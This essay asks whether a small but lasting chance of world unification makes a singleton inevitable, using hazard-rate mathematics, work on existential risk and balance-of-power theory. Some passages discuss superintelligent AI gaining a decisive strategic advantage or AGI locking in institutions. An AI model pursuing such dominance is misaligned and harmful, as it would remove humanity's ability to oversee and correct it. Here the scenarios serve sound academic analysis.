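# Does any lasting chance of world unification make a singleton inevitable?

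## What a singleton is and how the argument runs

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) gave the word this sense in *What is a Singleton?* He borrowed it from set theory, where it means a set with only one member. He also proposed the singleton hypothesis, that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, and thought it more likely true than not.

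A bolder claim starts from today's multipolar world, in which two or more independent powers share the top level. Suppose that in each century these powers have some chance of unifying, whether by conquest, agreement or some other route, and that nothing can undo the union once it exists. Then a singleton becomes nearly certain in the long run, even if the chance in any one century is small, because the chances build up over time.

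### The definition and its neighbours

Bostrom's singleton could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and could exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. He leaves nearly everything else open. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody was able to thwart. Its inhabitants might pursue different goals, as the citizens of a liberal democracy do. He even counts a universal moral code, provided that its followers favour one another and can monitor compliance well enough that holdouts find it in their interest to join. A convergence of all advanced cultures on the same values would count too. In his account, these cases share the ability to solve global coordination problems, such as an arms race that every participant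 would prefer to stop.

The blog Technically Exists (2018) points out that the first power may be impossible if taken literally. No agency could prevent every threat to itself if the universe ends, as it presumably will, and nothing could process information in a heat death. A more workable version is that a singleton can defeat any threat that a rival or a rebel could pose. Rivals have to include outsiders, because Bostrom would not count a government of the whole Earth as a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations lay within reach.

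Even on the charitable reading, the first power separates a singleton from several things that resemble it, including a world government. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, adapts Max Weber's definition of the state and defines a world government as a body with a monopoly on legitimate force throughout the world. That definition doesn't require the monopoly to last, and Assadi notes that a world government might rule for a million years and then dissolve into competing successor states. The economist James Yunker has proposed a looser scheme, a Federal Union of Democratic Nations. *Can a World State Remove the Threat of Nuclear...* describes it as a union in which each member would keep the right to secede and its own armed forces, including nuclear weapons. People might well call that a world government, even though any nuclear-armed member could leave it.

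Hegemony is dominance by one power that others may still challenge or outlast. Nineteenth-century Britain is an example. By Assadi's figures, the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15% and moved the country from the political margins to a leading diplomatic and military position. Its rivals stayed independent, and some of them later overtook it. A unipolar moment is a period in which one state has no equal, as the United States had none in the years after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. The term describes the distribution of power at a given time, and a unipolar world can become multipolar again without anyone losing a war.

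Assadi treats strong coordination between independent states as an alternative to world government, but the two can be hard to tell apart. He is unsure whether the United States under the Articles of Confederation, from 1781 to 1789, was one state or many. A worldwide confederation of that sort might qualify as a singleton under Bostrom's broad definition if it could reliably defend itself and enforce its decisions. The broad definition makes the argument's conclusion easier to reach, because there are more ways for a singleton to form, but it also makes the conclusion less informative, because "a singleton will form" then covers both a tyranny and a durable set of treaties.

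### Absorbing states and hazard rates

Two terms from probability theory make the argument precise. In a process that moves randomly between states, an absorbing state is one the process never leaves once it enters. A hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given period if it has not happened already. For human mortality, the hazard rate at age eighty is the share of people reaching eighty who die before eighty-one. For unification, it is the chance that a world still multipolar at the start of a century becomes a singleton before the century ends.

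In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Brian Tomasik describes a golf ball that moves at random all over a course. After a long time it might fall into a hole and stay there. The hole is the absorbing state, and the hazard rate is the chance that a ball still on the grass falls in on the next roll.

Tomasik was writing about a different question, whether a civilisation will one day stop its values from drifting, and he added caveats to the picture. The ball may never fall in, something may knock it out again, or something may destroy the golf course. He ended up leaning towards thinking that lasting goal preservation is pretty hard to achieve, so he plainly did not think the picture settles the question.

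Unlike a golf ball, states can anticipate the outcome and respond to it. Tomasik notes that when one power looks likely to dominate, others may band together against it or join it. The hazard rate for unification therefore depends partly on how people react when unification seems near, and their reactions could raise or lower it.

### The premises

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. In every period in which the world is still multipolar, the chance that it forms a singleton stays above some fixed floor greater than zero.
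2. A singleton is never undone; it is an absorbing state.
3. There is enough time, meaning many more periods than the average wait at the floor rate.
4. No other permanent outcome comes first.

Conclusion: in the long run a singleton is nearly certain.

The floor in premise 1 matters because a chance can stay above zero forever and still shrink so fast that it never adds up to near-certainty. How low the floor can be depends on premise 3. A chance of one in a thousand per century is negligible on the timescale of politics, but a million years contains ten thousand centuries, so the event would happen ten times on average if the trial kept repeating.

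Premises 1, 3 and 4 imply that a singleton will almost certainly form at some point. Premise 2, permanence, is needed only for the further claim that the world will end up in a singleton and remain there, which is the claim that makes the argument interesting.

Premises 1 and 4 overlap. Human extinction would violate only premise 4, because it would end the process. A permanent balance of power would violate both, because it is itself a lasting outcome and the chance of unification under it falls close to zero. Someone who doubts that the world must unify can therefore raise the same objection to either premise.

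### Where the reasoning appears

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman give the clearest statement of this reasoning, applied to stable states in general, in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They mainly argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, would make it feasible to build institutions that last millions of years. In a short passage on likelihood, they add that if society has a fixed probability of entering a stable state each year, we should expect it to enter one eventually. They consider this a solid reason to think that society will at some point stabilise some of its features.

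Locking in "some features" falls well short of forming a singleton. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in as an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before. Their first two examples are human extinction and a future in which independent groups send waves of colonists in different directions until global coordination becomes permanently infeasible. The second is close to the opposite of a singleton, and their reasoning applies to it equally well. Some form of lock-in may therefore be almost certain even if it is uncertain whether any particular form, such as a singleton, will occur.

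Their statement implies a singleton only with two further assumptions. The first is that the minimum yearly chance applies to unification specifically, because a steady yearly chance of entering some stable state could come entirely from extinction. The second is that the other stable states are impossible or far less likely than unification. If extinction and unification were equally likely in every period, each would come first half the time, and waiting longer would not improve unification's odds against extinction.

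The philosopher William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) gives reasons to doubt a shorter version of the argument, which claims that every lasting order short of extinction has to be a singleton because a divided world will always be unstable. A single country could use AGI to make its own constitution permanent while keeping a share of world power. Two countries could bind each other with a treaty that AI systems enforce. Or the world could keep a balance of power indefinitely if holding territory became much easier than seizing it, a condition called defence dominance. A strong enough set of treaties might count as a singleton under Bostrom's definition, but a balance of power between independent states would not.

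Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also address the worry that the chance of reaching a stable state might not stay above a fixed minimum. Suppose that many stable states are fairly likely now, but that later all of them become permanently very unlikely. They argue that at least some minimal stabilisation must then already have happened, because something is keeping society out of those states. This supports their general conclusion but counts against the inevitability of a singleton. If the chance of unification becomes permanently very small, the same reasoning suggests that the world has stabilised in a divided condition. They call world government "a real possibility", and their argument requires only that one would be feasible if enough of the world wanted it.

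MacAskill uses images similar to Tomasik's. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in a slot, and a ball rolling over hills comes to rest in some valley. Tomasik's golf ball keeps moving until it falls into a hole, however long that takes, whereas the roulette ball settles because it loses speed. MacAskill's reasons for expecting stability mostly resemble this loss of speed: rulers may stop dying of old age, and at technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which all major technologies have been invented, new inventions will no longer upset the political order. His book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) has a similar image of molten glass that might cool and set. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) quotes it together with his phrase "early plasticity, later rigidity".

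If history grows more rigid in this way, that would support premise 2, since a singleton in a rigid world would be hard to break. But it would also weaken the argument by limiting the number of tries at unification, and the world might become rigid while it was still divided.

MacAskill also does not present any kind of lock-in as inevitable. In a passage of the book quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), he says that eliminating the risk of value lock-in would be better than steering it towards good values. His concept of lock-in does not require world unity either. According to the paraphrase in *what is lock in*, it is enough for an ideology to control one area of the world for an extremely long time. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* also lists a permanent world government as only one of the things that AGI could help to lock in, along with the legal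 rights of digital beings and the allocation of resources in space.

Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* comes closer to premise 1. According to a reader's summary of its eleventh chapter (2020), he argues that a singleton could still form in a world that already contains several superintelligent systems. This could happen if a second technological transition gave one system a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower all the others together. The powers might also unify by treaty. So the chance of unification need not vanish when the first opportunity passes, and premise 1 depends on that. However, listing routes does not establish a lower bound on their combined probability, and none of these passages combines the four premises into an argument that a singleton is nearly certain.

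### Trend and chance

Bostrom's own case for the singleton hypothesis, in the 2005 note, instead draws on a historical trend, technology and the need for coordination.

Bostrom traces a trend towards larger units, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms, city-states and nation states to multinational organisations and regional alliances, and he says that extrapolating it points to a singleton. Assadi extends the trend backwards into biology, from single cells to simple multicellular organisms, then to organisms with differentiated parts and to animals that live in societies. But he also points out that history so far has always had many competing entities. No state has ever ruled the whole world, and no organism has contained all of life, except perhaps at life's very beginning.

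Bostrom expects surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control, better communication and artificial intelligence to make a singleton easier to establish, though he grants that widespread cryptography could make a centralised one harder. He also thinks an agency with a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology could keep everyone else from catching up. The argument from coordination is that independent powers may be unable to avoid arms races or a wasteful scramble for space, so support for a singleton could grow as these problems become more visible. A catastrophe might speed this up, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. But Bostrom adds that if the drawbacks of creating a singleton outweighed the benefits, enlightened resistance might make one less likely.

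Extrapolating a trend uses the past direction of change as evidence of its future direction. Accumulating a chance over many periods doesn't require change to have a direction. The world could spend the next ten thousand years splitting into ever smaller states, and a singleton would still be nearly certain eventually if the chance of unification never fell below a fixed floor above zero and the other premises held. The break-up of the European colonial empires in the twentieth century is evidence against the trend, but it does little to weaken the accumulation argument.

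The long absence of a world state, by contrast, is a bigger problem for the accumulation argument than for the trend argument. A believer in the trend can say that political units have not grown large enough yet. For the accumulation argument, every past century without unification is a trial in which the event failed to occur, and a long run of failures suggests a low hazard rate. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that a world government has not been technologically feasible for very long, so its absence so far is weak evidence about the future. That seems right, but if only the recent past counts, the historical record is too short to establish or refute a small floor on the hazard rate. Premise 1 then has to rest on an account of how unification could come about.

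The trend might supply part of that account. Fewer and larger powers could find it easier to strike a bargain, or one of them could find it easier to beat the rest. But the trend could also stop at a handful of large blocs that can neither absorb each other nor agree to merge. It also doesn't support premise 2, since growth in the size of states is no evidence that the largest one would last. On that point Bostrom says only that a singleton "might be perpetually stable", and only if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies develop far enough to prevent internal challenges.

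## When a repeated chance adds up to near-certainty

Without the fixed floor in premise 1, the argument can fail, because an event can have some chance of happening in every future century and still have a 98% chance of never happening.

### The product and the sum

Let h₁ be the hazard rate in the first century, h₂ the hazard rate in the second, and so on. A divided world has a chance of 1 − h₁ of still being divided when the first century ends. If it is, it has a chance of 1 − h₂ of staying divided through the second. Multiplying these chances gives the probability that no unification has occurred after n centuries:

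S(n) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

S stands for survival, the usual name for this quantity, and here it is the probability that the world stays divided. If the hazard rates in three successive centuries are 10%, 5% and 2%, the probability that the world stays divided through all three is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 84%.

The formula does not assume that the centuries are independent. Each hazard rate is conditional on the world having stayed divided until then, so a failed attempt at conquest in one century can raise or lower the rate in the next.

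When the periods become very short, the product turns into an exponential. If H(t) is the cumulative hazard, the sum of the hazard rates over all the time up to t, then

S(t) = e^(−H(t))

where e is about 2.718. Cumulative hazard is not itself a probability, and it can be larger than 1. A cumulative hazard of 0.69 corresponds to a 50% chance that the event has happened by then, 3.0 to a 95% chance and 4.6 to a 99% chance. Work on AI risk uses the same conversion. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), for instance, restates a 75% probability of catastrophe as a cumulative hazard of log 4, about 1.39, because e^(−1.39) is one quarter.

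Because of the exponential form, S(t) approaches zero only if H(t) grows without limit. If H(t) levels off at a finite value, S(t) levels off above zero, and the world has some chance of staying divided forever.

In *A product-sum lemma*, the Bristol mathematician Márton Balázs gives a short proof for separate periods such as centuries. If the hazard rates h are strictly between 0 and 1 and shrink towards zero, the infinite product of the terms (1 − h) is zero if and only if the sum of the hazard rates is infinite. Because 1 − x is at most e^(−x) for any x, the product is at most e raised to minus the sum, so an infinite sum makes the product zero. For small enough positive x, 1 − x is also at least e^(−2x). Once the hazard rates are small, the rest of the product is therefore at least e raised to minus twice the rest of the sum, which is above zero whenever the sum is finite. Hazard rates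 that do not shrink towards zero have an infinite sum, so the first inequality covers them too.

Unification is therefore certain in the end if and only if the cumulative hazard grows without limit, or the hazard rate in some single period is exactly 1. (Certain here means having a probability of one.)

A chance above zero in every period is neither sufficient nor necessary to make unification certain. Suppose unification were impossible in 999 of every thousand centuries and had a 1% chance in the remaining one. The cumulative hazard would still grow without limit, so unification would still be certain to happen eventually. The fixed floor in premise 1 guarantees the conclusion, but a defender of the argument could use a weaker premise.

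The intuition that a process must eventually enter any absorbing state it can reach probably comes from a standard textbook model. Wikipedia's *Absorbing Markov chain* defines an absorbing chain as one that has at least one absorbing state and can get to such a state from every other state in a finite number of steps. In the simplest version, there are finitely many states and the probabilities of moving between them never change. Absorption is then certain because, from any state, the process has at least a fixed positive chance of being absorbed within a set number of steps. The model also allows for indirect routes. Ten powers might have no chance of merging into one within a century, but they could become four, then two, then one.

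In this model, the chance has a floor because the probabilities don't change. Tomasik's golf ball rolls on a course that keeps its shape. If the holes shrank as it rolled, it might never fall into one. Technology, weapons and institutions all change, so assuming fixed probabilities for world politics requires an argument.

### Three paths for the hazard rate

If the hazard rate is a constant 1% per century, the average wait for unification is 100 centuries. The probability that it has happened reaches 50% after about 69 centuries and 95% after about 298. The median wait is shorter than the average because a few very long waits pull the average up. With a constant hazard rate, the time already passed doesn't change the expected further wait. If the world is still divided after 100 centuries, the expected further wait is another 100.

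Now suppose the hazard rate starts at 1% and halves every century, to 0.5%, 0.25% and so on. It never reaches zero, but the rates for all centuries add up to only 2%, so the chance that the world never unifies is about 98%. Nearly all the risk falls in the first few centuries.

In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) studies what it would take for anything, from the data on a hard drive to a civilisation, to last for ever. He converts an endless future with a falling risk into a number of "years at risk", which is how long it would take to accumulate the same total risk if the rate stayed at its starting level. If the hazard rate for unification halves every century, this comes to two centuries, so unification is no more likely over an infinite future than over two centuries at the starting rate.

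A hazard rate of 0.1/t, where t is the number of the century, falls between these cases: 10% in the first century, 5% in the second, 1% in the tenth and 0.1% in the hundredth. The sum of these rates grows without limit, though very slowly, so unification is eventually certain. The probability that the world is still divided falls to one half after about 53,000 years, and each further halving takes roughly 1,000 times as long as all the time before it. The probability reaches one quarter after about 54 million years and one eighth after about 55 billion years, which is around four times the present age of the universe.

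| Hazard rate per century | Unified after 10 centuries | After 100 | After 1,000 | After 10 million | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.99% | practically 100% | 100% |
| 1%, halving each century | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 0.1/t | 26% | 41% | 53% | 81% | 100% |

The 0.1/t path is close to the border between paths that make unification certain and paths that don't. Eubanks analyses paths that fall slightly faster, in proportion to 1/t raised to a power greater than one. If the power is 1.1 and the path again starts at about 10%, the hazard rates add up to a finite total, and the world has about a 35% chance of never unifying. In the thousandth century, the hazard rate is about 0.005% on this path and 0.01% on the 0.1/t path. No historian could tell these rates apart, though only the 0.1/t path makes unification certain. Whether unification is certain in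 the strict sense depends on how the hazard rate behaves in the infinitely distant future, which no amount of observation would settle.

### How much time there is

An infinite future is an idealisation. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the philosopher Toby Ord says the Earth will remain habitable for about a billion years. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, gives a more cautious estimate of hundreds of millions. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say in their Forethought report that life in space could plausibly survive for trillions of years.

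For a 95% chance of unification within any such limit, the cumulative hazard has to reach about 3. If the hazard is constant, that takes a rate of about 3 in ten million per century over a billion years, 0.03% per century over a million years, or 3% per century over ten thousand years.

The billion-year figure is an average of 3 in a billion per year over the whole period. It is hard to name a conceivable political event whose chance is confidently below that, which seems to support the argument. But a higher rate in the near future is not enough if it doesn't last. The path that starts at 1% per century and halves every century begins at more than 30,000 times the required average, yet its total is only 1/150 of the required 3.

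The required rate is also far too small to measure. Over five thousand years of recorded history, a rate of 3 in a billion per year would produce an average of 0.000015 unifications, so history would look the same as if the rate were zero.

The limit on time can also keep the total chance low when the hazard rate is constant but tiny. *What is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about Ord's book *The Precipice*, gives an example for existential risk. If the risk stayed at 1 in 100 trillion per year and an insurmountable limit, such as the death of the last stars, arrived after a trillion years, the total risk would be only about 1%. With infinite time, the same rate would make the event certain.

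The world may also run out of chances to unify before it runs out of time. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* separates state risk, which builds up with the time spent at a given level of capability, from step risk, which builds up with each gain in capability. The chance of unification could take both forms. Two blocs with large arsenals might have some chance of a decisive war in every year they remain rivals, which works like state risk. A new technology might give one bloc a brief opportunity to subdue the rest, which works like step risk.

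Step risk adds up over inventions, so its total is finite if the number of important inventions is finite. Suppose twenty more technological upheavals lie between the present and technological maturity, and each has a 5% chance of producing a singleton. The probability that at least one does is 64%. If there is no other route to unification, there is a 36% chance that a singleton never forms, however much time passes. The economist Charles Jones has used a similar "Russian roulette" model for dangerous technologies, in which each experiment carries its own risk. In that model, developing the technologies faster brings the danger forward without changing the total risk.

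### What "eventually" leaves open

Even if the cumulative hazard grows without limit, we cannot infer from that alone when unification would happen. At a constant 1% chance per century, the middle half of waiting times runs from about 2,900 to 13,800 years. At 0.1% per century, the cumulative chance takes roughly 300,000 years to reach 95%, about as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed.

In 1950 Bertrand Russell predicted that, unless something quite unforeseeable occurred, one of three things would happen before the end of the century: the end of human life, a reversion to barbarism after a catastrophic fall in population, or the unification of the world under a single government with a monopoly of the major weapons. None of them happened. The economist Robin Hanson quotes this forecast in *Is World Government Inevitable?*, where he says that he now inclines to think of world government as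 "very likely in the long run". Because Hanson gives no date, nothing that happens in the next fifty years could refute his forecast, which makes it safer than Russell's but much less useful for planning.

Hanson also thinks that even if a world government is inevitable, it would probably be best not to start it too early, before people can coordinate well enough. This is consistent because when and how an event happens can remain open even if it is certain to happen eventually.

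Suppose that the 1% hazard rate consists of 0.7% for unification by conquest and 0.3% for unification by treaty. Unification is then certain, and it comes by conquest about seven times in ten. If diplomats and soldiers halved the rate of conquest, unification would still be certain, but the average wait would rise from 100 centuries to about 154, and the share of conquests would fall from 70% to 54%. People who believed a singleton was inevitable could still reasonably devote their lives to influencing whether it was a democratic republic or a dictatorship, because the cumulative hazard doesn't depend on which it is.

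### The same arithmetic in the study of existential risk

Researchers on existential risk have worked through this mathematics for a different event. Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse or an unrecoverable dystopia. Such a catastrophe is permanent by definition, so it is an absorbing state. Asking whether humanity can avoid it for ever therefore has the same form as asking whether the world can stay divided for ever.

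Ord's examples, which *What is existential security* quotes, closely match the first two paths above. If humanity brought existential risk down to 1% per century and held it there, it would last another 100 centuries on average. If it instead cut the risk by a tenth in each successive century, to 0.9%, 0.81% and so on, it would have a chance of about 90.46% of never suffering an existential catastrophe. Ord compares the total risk to a budget that all future generations have to share. Existential security, his name for the goal, requires this total to stay small, even if the risk in any given century is not zero.

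Likewise, those who argue that a multipolar world will last do not have to show that unification will become impossible. If the chance of unification is 1% in the first century and shrinks by a tenth each century after that, there is about a 90% chance that it never happens.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) applies the condition to a model of economic growth in which the hazard rate of a man-made catastrophe depends on the level of technology. Long-run survival is possible in the model if and only if the cumulative risk is finite, which roughly means that the world must be on course to keep getting safer. If technology stops at a level where the hazard rate is above zero, the rate stays there and a catastrophe must eventually happen. Faster progress along the same path can help, because society spends less time at each dangerous level. A later version of the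 paper (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) contrasts this danger of stagnation with the earlier literature, which had studied settings where stagnation was perfectly safe.

If unification depends on technology in the same way, a divided world could not stay divided by freezing everything as it is. If conquest or merger had a constant chance of happening under those conditions, unification would eventually be certain. A world that moved quickly to conditions in which both were much harder might avoid unification.

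The 2024 paper also gives an example of how sensitive the result can be. Suppose dangerous capabilities grow in proportion to (1 + t)^k, while safety measures cut the risk in proportion to 1/(1 + t)². If k is less than 1, the cumulative risk is finite and survival is possible, but if k is above 1, the cumulative risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain. The risk at any given moment still shrinks towards zero as long as k is below 2, so when k is between 1 and 2, an observer would see the world getting steadily safer even though catastrophe was certain. Similarly, a falling hazard rate for unification refutes the argument only if it falls fast enough.

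Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the risk could fall that fast because safety is a luxury. As people grow richer, they lose less by giving up a little consumption and have more to lose from a catastrophe, so a sensible government spends more on safety. The hazard rate can then rise at first and fall later, even if each new technology is dangerous, and under some conditions it falls quickly enough for the total hazard to be finite. But Aschenbrenner also found in his 2020 draft that an eventual catastrophe may be impossible to avert if a larger economy adds a great deal of risk and safety research yields rapidly diminishing returns.

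The philosopher David Thorstad objects that writers on existential risk mostly assert, rather than argue, that the danger is temporary. According to a summary of his argument, he considers Aschenbrenner's 2020 model the best case for that claim, but thinks it ties risk to consumption, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from the growth of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that defenders have mostly just asserted the claim, but believe their newer model withstands his criticism.

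Thorstad's objection has a counterpart in the debate about unification. Someone who expects a lasting multipolar world has to explain why the hazard rate would fall quickly, whether because conquest becomes harder or because states lose interest in merging. Someone who expects a singleton also has to explain why the rate would not fall quickly, because a constant rate is as much a substantive claim about the far future as a falling one, and neither can be assumed by default.

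One result in this literature favours the view that a singleton is inevitable. Eubanks imagines someone who stores data on hard drives, each with a 50% chance of failing in any year. The owner adds a drive every year and replaces those that fail, so the data is lost only if every drive fails in the same year. If the drives fail independently, the data has about a 29% chance of lasting for ever. But if there is also a constant chance, however small, that something destroys all the drives at once, that chance drops to zero.

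Independent states resemble the drives in this respect, since a singleton requires all of them to lose their independence. A growing number of powers could make that ever less likely. But the hazard rates of the different routes to unification add up, and if even one route keeps a fixed chance of success, the total over time grows without limit, however quickly the others close. Sceptics therefore have to show that every route closes fast enough to keep the total finite.

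### When nobody knows the hazard rate

So far we have treated the hazard rate as known. Nobody knows the rate for world unification, and this uncertainty changes the results.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a hundred-sided die has one marked face and a 50% chance that all its faces are blank. The chance of seeing the mark on the first roll is 0.5%. With unlimited rolls, the chance of ever seeing it rises to 50%, not 100%, because a blank die will never show a mark.

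Someone might give 50% credence to a constant hazard rate of 1% per century for unification and 50% to a rate of zero, perhaps because a balance of power might be permanently stable. Their probability for eventual unification should then be 50%. The expected hazard rate starts at 0.5% per century but falls over time, because every century without unification is evidence for the rate of zero.

A world with a 1% chance of unifying each century has only a 37% chance of staying divided for 100 centuries, whereas a world with no chance of unifying is certain to stay divided. After 100 centuries without unification, credence in the 1% rate should therefore have dropped from 50% to about 27%, and the expected hazard rate from 0.5% to about 0.27% per century. After 300 centuries, the expected rate is below 0.05%. Over all time, the expected rates sum to only about 0.69, a cumulative hazard that corresponds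 to a 50% chance of unification.

A classic theorem shows where the mistaken reasoning goes wrong. Prokhorov's *Borel-Cantelli lemma*, in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics*, states that if the probabilities of a series of events have a finite sum, then with probability one only finitely many of the events occur. If the sum is infinite and the events are independent, infinitely many of them occur. Each roll of the die has a 0.5% chance of showing the mark, so the probabilities have an infinite sum. But the rolls are not independent, because the same unknown fact about the die affects all of them. Prokhorov notes that the result for infinite sums extends to certain classes of dependent events, but the die rolls are not in one of those classes.

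The chance of unification in each century accumulates only if it is a fact about the world. A person who says "I cannot rule out unification in any century" is describing their own knowledge, and could truthfully repeat this for a million years even if unification was never going to happen. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make a similar distinction in their work on lock-in for Forethought. They use what they call pseudo-objective probability, which is roughly what an extremely well-informed observer would predict after watching millions of civilisations like ours. An ordinary person can be 50% confident that this observer would assign a high probability. Premise 1 has to be about the observer's probability, and we can be quite unsure whether the premise is true.

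The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky relies on the same distinction in a passage Tomasik quotes. Yudkowsky argues that an AI which rewrites itself a billion times without proving each change correct is guaranteed to go wrong, because it has "a conditionally independent failure probability each time". An AI that proves its changes correct might still fail for other reasons, but it has some chance of working. A flaw that is either present from the start or absent does not become more likely with each rewrite.

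If politics always leaves some minute possibility of unification, a hazard rate of exactly zero deserves no credence, and unification is again certain in infinite time. But this makes little practical difference. Replacing the rate of zero with one in a billion per century raises the chance of unification within a billion years from 50% to about 50.5%.

### What a record of failures can show

If the hazard rate is unknown, the history of attempts at unification might help to estimate it. Ord reasons this way about natural disasters in the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice*, an interview about his book. Humanity has survived for about 2,000 centuries, so the natural risk of extinction is probably below about 1 in 1,000 per century. At that rate, humanity would have had only a 14% chance of lasting so long, and the chance would have been even lower at higher rates.

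States have existed for about 50 centuries, and none has ruled the whole world. By the usual 95% standard, this record rules out a constant chance of unification above about 6% per century. It is consistent with a chance of 1% or zero. If only the last century counts, because nobody could have governed the whole planet before then, the same test rules out only chances above 95% per century.

A more formal method starts from a prior, a spread of credence over the possible rates before looking at the evidence. Suppose the hazard rate is constant and every value from 0 to 100% per century is equally credible at first. After 50 centuries without unification, the chance of unification in the next century is 1 in 52, or about 1.9%. This is an instance of Laplace's rule of succession. The chance of getting through m more centuries without unification is

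51 / (51 + m)

The formula comes from averaging (1 − h)^m over all possible rates h, with each rate weighted by how well it fits the 50 centuries of failure. It gives a 50% chance of unification after 51 more centuries and a 95% chance after 969. Treating the average rate of 1.9% as known gives about 36 and 154 centuries instead. The gap is large because the longest waits occur when the true rate is low, and using only the average rate ignores that possibility. Under the formula, unification is certain to happen eventually, but the expected wait is infinite.

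That certainty comes entirely from the prior, and the same historical record gives much lower chances under other priors. A uniform spread over all rates gives no weight to a rate of exactly zero, so using it means assuming that unification has a constant chance above zero. If we instead start with 50% credence in a rate of zero and spread the other 50% evenly over all rates, 50 centuries without unification raise the credence in zero to 98%, and the chance of eventual unification is only about 1.9%. This prior weakens the argument too much, because an even spread puts most of its weight on high rates that history has already ruled out. With 50% on zero and 50% on a rate of 1% per century, the chance of eventual unification after the same 50 centuries is about 38%.

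How one counts the routes can also change the answer. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) considers the fraction of civilisations that survive the threats they face. If there is one threat and every survival rate is equally credible, a civilisation's prior chance of surviving in the long run is one half. If there are N independent threats, and the same assumption holds for each, the chance is (1/2)^N, which is about one in a thousand for ten threats.

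Anyone who approached unification in this way could get almost any answer by changing how they divided up the possibilities, without learning anything new about the world. If they treated unification as a single possibility, it would have a 50% prior chance of never happening. If they divided it into ten routes, such as nuclear blackmail, a federation that keeps admitting members or a monopoly on some new weapon, and gave each an independent 50% chance, the chance of it never happening would fall to about 0.1%.

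## Whether conquest of the whole world stays possible

Conquest is one way the world could be unified, so anyone who believes a multipolar world will last has to rule it out. Large differences in growth between powers and new weapons that favour the attacker would make it more likely that one power defeats all the others, while alliances against the leader, nuclear arsenals and strong defences would make it less likely.

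### How one power could pull ahead

Assadi discusses two ways a country could become able to conquer the world. Its economy could outgrow everyone else's, or weapons could change so much that conquest no longer requires a large economic lead.

Assadi suggests that an acceleration like Britain's industrial revolution might take a country from about 15% of world output, roughly the share of China or the United States today, to about 95%. That would be a much bigger leap than Britain's. When Britain went from 1% to 15%, its economy grew about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's, but going from 15% to 95% would require relative growth of about 108-fold. Advanced AI is the most discussed candidate for a jump of that size. But he adds that several countries might speed up at nearly the same time, which would leave the balance of power much as it was.

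The leader can pull ahead without speeding up if its rivals stop growing. Assadi points out that economic stagnation or near-stagnation has been the norm in human history, and that a coalition that kept growing at modern rates could overtake rivals who had stalled. But a country that starts with 15% of world output and grows two percentage points a year faster than everyone else needs about 236 years to reach 95%.

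Over two centuries the rivals have plenty of time to notice and copy what works. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, writing for Forethought, mention that Japan almost completely suppressed guns while isolated, and that its government rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Stagnation leads to conquest only if the rivals can't catch up or are attacked before they do.

A conqueror may also come from outside the great powers. Assadi imagines someone in 600 AD wondering whether any state would come to control the whole Middle East and North Africa. The natural candidates were Sassanian Persia and the Byzantine Empire, and anyone who considered only those two would have missed the rise of Islam. Assadi gives the example while discussing the voluntary formation of a world government, but Arab armies unified much of the region by force. They had destroyed the Persian empire by 651, and within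 about a century of Muhammad's death in 632 the caliphs ruled from Spain to Central Asia.

This supports premise 1, because an estimate based only on the present great powers will leave out part of the hazard, though we can't tell from this how large that part is. The same movement that conquered Persia failed twice to take Constantinople, and medieval Christians and twentieth-century Marxist-Leninists, who Assadi says also hoped to unite the world, never came close to doing so.

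### Coalitions against the leader

Suppose three powers hold 40, 30 and 30 units of strength. If the strongest conquers one of the others and absorbs its strength, it will have 70 units against the third power's 30. The third power therefore has a good reason to defend the victim, and together they have 60 units against 40. According to balance-of-power theory, states generally behave this way, so a bid for dominance provokes an alliance that defeats it. Examples from European history since the seventeenth century include the coalitions against Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler.

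The third power could instead join the strongest in dividing up the victim, which would leave the two of them with 55 and 45 units. It would gain 15 units but would then have no possible ally against a stronger neighbour. Political scientists call joining the stronger side bandwagoning. *Bandwagoning for Profit* (Schweller 1994) notes that scholars of international relations have traditionally expected states to balance against a rising power, while practitioners have long expected them to bandwagon. If the practitioners are right, early conquests make later ones easier.

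Even states that want to stop the leader may prefer to leave the task to others. Before the Second World War, European states that believed defence had the advantage tended to do this, because they expected the front-line states to hold out. So a defensive advantage, which should make conquest harder, can also weaken the coalitions that prevent it. The danger is greatest if the defenders overestimate their defences.

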